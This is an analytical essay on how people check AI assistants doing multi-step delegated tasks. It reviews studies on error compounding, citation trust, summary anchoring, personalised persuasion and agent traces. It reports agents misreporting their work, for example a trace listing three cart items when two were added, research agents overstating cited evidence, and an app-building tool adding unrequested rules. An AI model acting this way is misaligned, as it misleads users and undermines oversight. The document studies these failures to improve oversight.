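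The assistant handled all four stages of the household's original request. It could have done so with the household as consultant, approver or observer, and the chance of catching the missing water cover would probably have differed a lot between those roles.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with an agent that has to write a report. The agent asks a consultant what the report should be like, but it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. If the approver says no, it offers other formats. An approver can therefore veto a choice without having thought about what a good one would be. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged approvers will accept everything, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important enough to ask about. With an observer, even simple errors can build up over many steps, because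 the user can't correct them along the way.

They also accept that involving users can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow. Their framework is a proposal for designers, and they did not measure how many mistakes users catch in each role.

### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose that the assistant takes six steps to renew the policy and that each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six succeed is

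0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

If each step has an independent 3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 17% over six steps and 46% over twenty.

Whether a check is worth making therefore depends on the number of steps. Suppose an error costs $200, and a check costs $5 of the user's time and finds half of all errors. For a one-step job with a 3% chance of error, a check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × $200 = $3, so it isn't worth making. For a six-step job, it saves almost $17. A user who has learned from short questions that the assistant is nearly always right, and treats long jobs the same way, will skip checks that would have saved more than three times their cost.

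The steps are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the odds of a failure in another. Often they aren't, because an assistant that misunderstands the request may get several steps wrong at once. If each step fails 3% of the time but the failures always happen together, all six steps succeed in 97% of runs. If no run has more than one failure, all six succeed in 82% of runs. The 83% for independent steps is therefore close to the worst case for steps that are 97% reliable on average. When errors cluster, fewer runs go wrong, but those that do contain more mistakes.

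A bigger difficulty is that steps may not stay 97% reliable. A wrong figure from an early step can spoil later ones, and in a long run the assistant may lose the user's original instructions from its context window. But later steps sometimes repair earlier ones, as when a programming agent reruns its tests and fixes what failed.

A verification step can improve the odds. If a check after every step finds and fixes half of the errors, each step succeeds 98.5% of the time and all six succeed 91% of the time. A single check at the end that fixes half of the failed runs works about as well, at 92%, so more checks help little unless they also find a larger share of the errors. Checking early can still be better because there is less to look through, and because a check after the payment may be too late.

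Checks can also introduce errors. If the verifier makes 1% of correct steps wrong, the figure falls from 91% to 86%, and at about 1.5% the benefit is gone. An assistant that checks its own work may also miss the same things twice, as some participants did in Ma and colleagues' study.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), of Microsoft Research, measured how errors build up in practice. Their paper, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, describes a test with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of model behind current assistants.)

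They used pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. Software specific to each field compared the content of the two versions. For a recipe, reordering the ingredients carried no penalty, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 did. Each model went through ten such pairs, or twenty edits, and was also given some irrelevant documents.

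The three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost an average of 25% of the content over the twenty edits, and the average loss for all 19 models was 50%. The damage mostly came from a few severe errors rather than many small ones. Python code was the exception to these losses, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Even the best model met the researchers' standard for delegated work in only 11 of the 52 fields. That standard was preserving at least 98% of the content. A programmer who has come to trust an assistant with Python files might therefore badly misjudge how it will handle accounting files.

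The results also allow a rough test of the arithmetic above. If a model lost the same proportion of the content in every pair of edits, its score after the first pair would be enough to predict its score after the tenth.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
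| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All five models did better than predicted. Perhaps the early edits damaged the most fragile parts of a document and left the sturdier ones. The comparison is rough, because the scores measure how much content survived rather than how often every edit succeeded. But GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after twenty, so a short trial is a poor guide to how a model will handle a long job.

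When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models lost another 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4 lost only 3.

Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the test as a deliberate stress test of work with little human checking. It reports losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, and under 1% for Python. It also notes that the test used simple tools, that commercial products can reduce such errors with verification loops and field-specific software, and that the researchers did not measure task completion or user satisfaction. All the models in the table now have successors, so the exact percentages matter less than how the losses grew.

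Nobody reviewed the documents between edits, so the study is evidence about p in long jobs, not over-delegation itself. It shows how much damage a user could miss by not checking until the end.

### Dividing the work so that people can check it

An assistant can handle more stages of a job without reducing the user's control if it divides the job into visible parts. The user can then step in at several points instead of only accepting or rejecting a single result at the end. For example, if an assistant gathering roofing quotes shows the user the roof's age before it requests any, the user can correct a mistake in seconds.

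Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone. More than 420 people, none recruited as experts, answered the same questions as GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. The researchers tried two kinds of help on the 191 questions where the model was least confident.

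In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before they gave their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). People also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Seeing two answers apparently made people more willing to accept a good answer but not much better at rejecting a bad one.

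In the other version, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This time the benefit was not concentrated on the questions the model had got right. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It didn't change on questions about deception and fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

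The failure on deception shows what can go wrong when the assistant decides how to divide the work. Some of these questions were about whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model created subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about the AI's behavior. People could check every subtask and still not answer the question. Similarly, an assistant could ask the household to confirm the address, the start date and the value of the contents without mentioning water damage.

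It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from people's checking. On the long texts, the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so most of the 25 points probably came from the model's own work. Xu and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks, writing in one place that they did and in another that they did not. They attribute the overreliance in the two-answer version to people seeing the model's answers, but if people saw them in both versions, there must be another explanation. The numbers of questions are also small, and the drop on GPQA Diamond comes from at most 15 questions.

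People also had little to add. Across the wider set of questions, the model was wrong while most people were right only 8.9% of the time, and the best way of combining their answers beat the model alone by 0.4 points. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted which of its answers were wrong no better than chance. An assistant that consulted its user only when unsure would therefore often ask for help on the wrong questions. Experts might add more in their own fields, but this study didn't test that.

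### What must be visible at each handoff

A user who sees only a list of finished stages may still not know what changed between them. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, use the term handoff observability for whether an interface shows this. They list five kinds of change that a user should be able to see and challenge. In the insurance example, these would be:

- Purpose: "renew our insurance" turned into "buy the cheapest policy".
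- Decision rights: the assistant, and not the household, decided to leave the current insurer.
- Evidence: the roof's age came from an old email, and one insurer dropped out because it wanted a phone call.
- What a status message covers: "insured for another year" confirms that a policy exists, but not that it matches the old one.
- Ways to put things right: the household can correct the roof's age and ask for new quotes, but after the payment it can only cancel on the insurer's terms.

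Kadir and colleagues based the list on a tool that builds classroom apps from a teacher's description. The tool expands the description into a specification, plans the app, generates it and checks it. The researchers traced six attempts from a workshop for educators. The early stages added rules the teachers hadn't asked for, such as a review by an administrator, and later stages sometimes replaced a teacher's specific idea with something more generic. Two drafts passed an automatic check of their packaging and security, although an earlier automated analysis had raised reservations. It remained unclear whether these apps did what the teachers wanted. Four attempts from one account produced nothing usable, and the error messages used internal terms that didn't explain what to change. Six attempts are too few to show how common these problems are, but they show that a draft can pass every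 check on the screen and still not be what the user asked for.

Showing everything would not solve this. Mateescu (2026) argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that oversight breaks down when chains of delegation become too complex for users to follow or revise. A full trace of fifty steps could have that effect, but four stages have only three handoffs, and a few lines at each might be enough. Before comparing the quotes, for example, the assistant could show the roof's age, the email where it found that age and the insurer it had left out, while the household still had time to correct the age and make the phone call.

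## Which information sources the assistant uses

The household could easily have checked the roof's age, because it came from one short email about something they knew well. Assistants also rely on sources that users can't check as easily, or at all.

### What a user can do with a source

Suppose the assistant says water-damage cover isn't worth the extra $110 a year. It could have based that on any of four kinds of source.

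| Kind of source | What the claim might rest on | What the household can do |
|---|---|---|
| One the user can open and judge, such as a web page or a contract | An insurers' association page on how often pipes burst in houses of this age | Read the page and see whether the figure fits their house |
| One that only the assistant can read at that scale | 3,000 customer reviews | Read a few of them |
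| One about the user: email, saved memory, inferred traits | The saved note "prefers the cheapest option" | Say at once whether it is true, if they ever see it |
| Training | Patterns in the text that the model learned from | Look for a separate source |

Checking the first source takes a few minutes. A small sample of the reviews might reveal a serious mistake by the assistant, but not a slight one. The household knows better than anyone whether the saved note is right, but may not know that the note exists. An inferred trait, such as a guess from somebody's purchases that they are short of money, is even harder to spot because nobody wrote it down. Nobody can inspect the training at all. In the checking rule, the source affects both how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to find a mistake.

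Users often can't tell which kind of source an answer came from. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that 8.8% of 2,848 answers from four AI search engines had no citations, which suggests that the engines sometimes answer from training alone. Even an answer with citations may have come from training alone, because a system can write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

### Why it is partly reasonable to defer

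An assistant that has read 3,000 reviews has more information than a household that has read four, so the household should give the assistant's conclusion some weight. But if the two disagree, the household can't tell whether the assistant found something important in the other 2,996 reviews, misread them, or gave water damage less weight than the household would.

Assistants differ in how much of their evidence a user could realistically get to know. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two web research agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. The agent built on an OpenAI model cited about seven sources per report, and 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. The agent built on an Anthropic model cited about 35 sources per report and 391 different sources in all. On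 average, two of its reports shared only 5% of their sources, so a user who repeated the request would have had almost entirely new sources to check.

A long list of citations can also overstate how much an assistant has read. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited in 65 research reports, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna mostly worked from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Sharma and Suchdev's Anthropic agent also wrote all its reports from search results, without opening any pages.

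An extract that short may give a paper's main finding but leave out the conditions under which it holds. Singha Roy and colleagues think this is one reason research agents overstate their evidence. To measure the overstatement, they took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents and another collected passages that limited or contradicted it. A model then compared the conclusion with both sets and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant material overstatement. About a quarter of the conclusions by OpenAI's Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with about nine in ten of those by Google's Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, since a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

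A household has some reason to defer to an assistant that has read more than its members have, but a list of forty links is weak evidence that the assistant has read forty pages.

### Citations that people don't open

Readers tend to treat a citation as a sign of quality even if they never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The researchers found these citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. For some participants, they replaced these with links from other people's questions.

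People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The detailed results give little support to the abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers random links that people had checked, and the trust ratings were about the same (7.55 with the links and 7.73 without). Participants checked citations in just under 10% of the answers that had any, and checking only meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address.

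Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how links affect people's answers as well as their trust. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The assistant's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. With links but no explanation, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers, compared with 78% when they saw only the answer. But links also raised people's confidence in their final answer when the assistant was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

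Some of the improvement probably came from reading the sources. People opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. However, the people who clicked may already have been more careful. All the links were real and relevant, and fake or irrelevant ones would presumably help less.

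Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, which creates a trade-off for designers. The last column below applies Kim and colleagues' results to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy when the assistant was right | When it was wrong | Overall, if it is right 90% of the time |
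|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 74% |

Links alone protected best against wrong answers. But on these figures, links with an explanation lead to more correct answers overall once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% assistant would do better than any of the four groups. The last column is only a rough guide, because people would presumably come to trust such an assistant more than the one in the experiment. Still, it shows that the design that lets the fewest errors through may not leave people with the most correct answers.

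Outside experiments, people seem to open sources even less often. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on one of the cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of those without. The 1% counts only clicks on the first three sources in each summary, and many searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

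Checking citations is also hard work. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers, and 96 said that verifying citations in the text took substantial mental effort. Users of AI assistants have less training in this and often face more citations. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found an average of 44 citations in answers about medication. A few very large ChatGPT answers raised that average, but the typical answer still had about ten citations, more than most people would open.

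### Reading the summary first

A summary can also affect how people judge the evidence they read after it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 people and four products sold on Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four real reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgments, so a product could be "easy to set up" in one and hard to set up in the other.

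The researchers estimated that a summary shifted people's feelings about a product towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by 0.4 points when they read it after. Negative summaries that came first had by far the largest effect, about 1.5 points compared with 0.3 for positive ones, possibly because the product descriptions had already left people fairly positive, with little room to go higher. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary.

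Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whatever they see first. But participants who started with a summary still changed their minds after reading the reviews, and changed them more when the reviews contradicted the summary. In this experiment, the summary's influence was fairly easy to overcome once people read the reviews, which the experiment required them to do. In the browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, people who saw a summary went on to a cited source or a search result in only about one visit in ten.

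People also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary influenced them more than the reviews, yet they ranked the reviews as more helpful. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. A warning not to trust AI summaries might not help these people much, since they already thought they were relying on the reviews.

The summaries in the experiment were more one-sided than most real ones, and four reviews are easy to read. With 3,000 reviews, the household would need the summary much more and have much less chance of correcting it.

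### Advice built on facts about the user

An assistant that knows a user's circumstances can give better advice. For example, a household with no savings has a good reason to avoid a $1,500 deductible. But the same facts can make an argument more persuasive without making it better.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) separated the two. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of the stock market to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI, and then rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that people could defend any order. Of the six possible rankings, the AI argued for one that the researchers had assigned in advance.

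For half of the participants, the AI had instructions to link every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household, and to appeal to their values. The evidence about the companies stayed the same. In this group, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and they also moved closer to the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality, which the researchers varied separately, had no clear effect.

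The AI's ranking did not depend on the participant, so the personal facts cannot have been the reason for it. The AI fitted those facts to whichever ranking it had. An assistant could similarly tell a family with young children that a cheap insurance policy leaves more money for the children, or that a more comprehensive one protects their home, and either argument would sound tailored to that family.

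Participants noticed the tailoring, and those who received it said the AI had influenced them more. But they didn't rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, so a company relying on satisfaction ratings would probably have missed the effect. Participants who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved the most towards it, even though they were less inclined to think it was right.

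However, the personal facts made no detectable difference to how likely participants said they were to invest in each company. An ordinary assistant would also be unlikely to mention somebody's income or living arrangements in every reply. But assistants are gaining access to more of this information. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

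### Criteria that no source contains

A user who opened every source might still not learn why the assistant preferred one option. In some of Sharma and Suchdev's runs, the request asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, and neither agent asked what that meant. Six of the twelve resulting reports named a company with stronger growth prospects. In four of these, the OpenAI agent considered risk or predictability and picked Microsoft. In the other two, the Anthropic agent went by how fast each company was growing and picked Alphabet.

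When the request mentioned resilience instead, all nine reports that named a more resilient company chose Microsoft. The OpenAI agent cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising downturns, and the Anthropic agent cited its credit ratings. A credit rating measures how likely a company is to repay its debts, which may not be what a user worried about a recession means by resilience.

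Six reports from one task on one day can't show how often two agents will disagree, but they do illustrate how a user can leave a decision open without noticing. The household asked for "a good price" without saying whether that meant the lowest price or the best value for the same cover.

Sharma and Suchdev suggest that an agent should list its proposed criteria before it starts, let the user change them, and mark in the report which ones the user chose. They haven't tested this with users, and they point out that reviewing criteria takes time, especially for people who don't know the subject. The household could probably review criteria like "lowest price" or "same cover for less" more easily than it could choose between two ways of measuring business risk.

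### Settings and what they cost

A user or deployer can limit an assistant to approved sources, such as a company's own files or a handful of consumer organisations. A short list makes answers easier to check, because people can get to know the sources and learn which to doubt. But the assistant misses everything outside the list, and whoever draws it up can bias the answer. Sharma and Suchdev's OpenAI agent relied on a narrow set of documents without being told to, and most of them were the two companies' accounts of themselves. An assistant with few sources still has to choose its criteria, as that agent did when it decided how to judge growth.

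A second option is to link each claim to the passage that supports it, so that the user doesn't have to search a long document. The layout of the sources also matters. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people use an AI research assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. The sources appeared in a collapsible list, in a list at the end of each answer, in a card that popped up under the mouse, or in a sidebar next to the sentences that cited them. The pop-up cards made it easy to check a source while reading. But as the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence. The scores came from an automated assessment. Because everyone had to cite at least four sources, the experiment doesn't show whether a sidebar would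 get people to look at sources they could ignore.

Links to passages work best for single facts. A claim such as "this policy excludes burst pipes" needs only one passage. "This is the best policy for you" depends on many, including some that the assistant may have left out, so the conclusion could be too strong even if every link is accurate.

An assistant can partly address this by showing dates and conflicts. Dates are easy to show, and "from an email of March 2019" next to the roof's age would have been enough to alert the household. Conflicts take more work to find and more space to explain. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two models the full text of the documents they had cited and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the full text or only the instructions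 helped less. The reports also became 30% to 40% longer.

People do use conflicts when they can see them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Conflicts can also leave people less satisfied. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, 81% of Wang and colleagues' participants felt they had enough information to decide, down from 89%. That may be a fair reaction to mixed evidence, but a company that wants quick purchases has little reason to encourage it.

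Judging by Wang and colleagues' results, a summary would probably influence people less if the evidence came first. It would also be much less useful, since people would have to read the evidence before reaching the assistant's answer. This would be a nuisance for a question about opening hours. A compromise for bigger decisions is to show two or three pieces of evidence first, including one that counts against the answer, though the assistant would still choose which ones to show.

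Memory needs somewhat different controls. If the household could view and edit it, they could find the note about cheap options and delete it or limit it to flights. This takes some time and works only if they think to look. It would help if the assistant showed the note whenever it used it, along with the date and occasion it was saved.

Visibility may not be enough, however, because Rahman and colleagues' participants noticed the tailoring and were influenced anyway. Switching memory off before a large decision is a stronger measure. As a rough indication of the benefit, 35% of participants changed their ranking when the AI had no personal facts about them, compared with 59% when it did. But without memory, the assistant also loses facts that should affect its advice, such as an allergy or a tight budget, and the user has to supply them again. The assistant can still influence the user,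 since 27% of participants changed their ranking after talking to an AI with neither personal facts nor a matching tone.

### Whether more sources make up for harder checking

One could object that this attention to checking is misplaced. If an assistant that reads forty sources makes fewer mistakes than one that reads three, people may be better off with the one that reads more, even if they can't check its sources.

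Whether that is true depends partly on the user. Suppose an answer from three sources is wrong 10% of the time, an answer from forty is wrong 6% of the time, and a mistake costs $500. Someone who never checks loses an average of $50 per answer with three sources and $30 with forty, so the objection is right. But someone who spends $5 worth of time checking the three sources and catches 60% of the mistakes loses an average of $25, including the time, which is less than the $30 they would lose with forty sources they couldn't check. Most people open very few sources, so the first case is probably more common.

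There is little evidence that more sources mean fewer mistakes, as the example assumes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% of its answers, the lowest rate of the chatbots tested, but was right 94% of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and was right 85% of the time. In Singha Roy and colleagues' data, systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, though this result just missed statistical significance. Within any one system, reports with more citations were neither better nor worse. Neither study varied the number of sources while keeping everything else the same, so extra sources may still help.

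Reports did improve when the models made better use of the documents they had already cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full text of these documents and asked them to revise their reports, Luna's score on criteria written by experts rose by 4.1 points, from 68.3, and Sonnet 5's by 9.7 points, from 64.4. Giving the models only the passages for and against each conclusion worked at least as well, with gains of 4.4 and 12.0 points, although these passages were about a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents.

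An assistant could therefore read widely and still give its user something short enough to check. Even the selected passages ran to thousands of words per report, so the assistant would have to narrow them further, perhaps to the two or three that matter most for the conclusion and the strongest one against it. For the water-damage question, the household might see the figure for burst pipes in houses like theirs, the typical cost of repairs, and a review from someone who regretted going without the cover.

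## Reading the record of what the assistant did

To inspect an assistant's work after the fact, a user needs a trace that records what happened accurately, is complete enough to include any error, and lets them find the important part in the time they have. Even a careful reader is unlikely to find an error that the trace omits or misreports.

It is hard to make a record of an assistant's actions both complete and short enough to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions with programming agents, which carried out a median of 59 actions per session. At ten seconds per action, a full trace of that length would take about ten minutes to read. The agents' closing reports were much shorter, with a median of four claims, but on average they referred to only about 9% of the actions. The model whose work the user wants to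 check usually chooses those claims, so a shortened record can be less accurate as well as less complete.

### Three studies of one agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can check an agent's work from its trace. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent worked in Magentic-UI, an interface through which it browses the web, runs code and handles files. The interface displays the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Users can also edit the plan, approve important actions and take over the browser.

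In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The hardest was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed but still didn't reach the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. An easier task, adding a pizza to an online cart, went wrong in one of nine attempts. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

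These results show that the standard trace often wasn't enough, but not how much it contributed to the failures. They count the agent's mistakes together with people's failure to correct them, and nobody did the same tasks with a different trace.

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished results, some of them wrong.

| Display | What it shows | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time |
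|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best and took longest. But the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23, and each display came with its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants also had trouble connecting the specification to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. On average, people liked the full trace least, but those who ranked the displays for checking put it first.

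For the last study, the researchers attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the lines and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the results were wrong.

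| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g compares the difference between two averages with the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. People who caught an error did so an average of 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives roughly 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that people took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

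The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. Across all judgements, including those where people missed an error or the result was right, it saved only 12 seconds on average. Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The reported averages imply that the two extra correct judgements came from right results that people no longer rejected, and that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. The checklist therefore did not help them catch more errors, and it left them surer about the ones they missed.

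A study of 12 people can reveal what kinds of mistakes people make, such as overlooking an estimated price, but it can't reliably distinguish a modest improvement from none. When 12 people try both versions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the average improvement is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual improvements. The rise in misplaced confidence is also less certain than it looks, because its interval barely excludes zero and the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

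If the rise is real, the green ticks could be the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick, which made the mistake easier to believe. One participant said the display seemed completely confident.

### Whether a reasonable process persuades people

When people accepted a wrong result with one of the shorter displays, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this kind of reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. The argument that a trace can mislead people in this way goes roughly as follows:

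1. Users often can't check a result directly, so they judge it by how the assistant got there.
2. They judge the process by whether the steps look sensible.
3. Errors tend to happen inside sensible steps, which look the same whether or not something went wrong.
4. Showing users the steps therefore makes them more likely to accept wrong results.

The third premise holds for the aquarium task, where looking up the youth price was a sensible step, but it isn't always true. Six participants also used the process to find errors or gaps. One noticed that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, although the task required this check.

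The conclusion also needs a comparison with people who see no process at all, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each group had 25 people, who each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

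| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, and the two-sided version lowered it by seven, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so either difference could be due to chance.

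So the conclusion does not hold for the reasoning traces in this experiment, although seeing them did not help people reject wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions, explanations did make people accept more wrong answers, so the effect may depend on the task or on how one-sided the explanation is.

People may also judge the process by the result. In Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 people each read an AI's moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, along with its reasoning. Those who agreed more with the judgement trusted the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning (−0.29). Finding an error may have caused some of the disagreement, so the correlations don't prove that agreement makes people careless. Still, a household pleased to hear it has saved $280 may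 read the steps less critically.

### Why a full list buries errors and a summary hides them

In a full list, the line that reveals a mistake looks much like the lines around it. A user has to read dozens of correct lines to reach the one about an estimated price, and may be skimming by then. Magentic-UI's users complained that the text was long and repetitive. One said that if they missed something when it happened, it was hard to go back and find it.

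A summary usually groups actions by their purpose, so "Looked up ticket prices" could describe an agent that found every price or one that made up a price it couldn't find. Whoever writes the summary has to recognise the revealing detail as important in order to keep it. If a model misreads a price and doesn't detect the error, it can't be expected to flag the mistake in its summary. The agent could have flagged the estimated youth price, because the failed search was in its context.

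Readers are also worse at noticing omissions than mistakes. Park and colleagues planted errors in some of the reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it contained an invented detail, but only 39% where it skipped something essential. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors, so a confident summary that leaves something out is especially hard to check.

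The obvious compromise is a short overview with links to the details, like the one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built. Mittal and colleagues suggest a variation that groups the actions by the goals the user set instead of by time. In the insurance example, everything the assistant did about water damage would appear in one place, which would be empty if it had done nothing. They haven't tested whether this helps people find errors.

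### Logs and explanations

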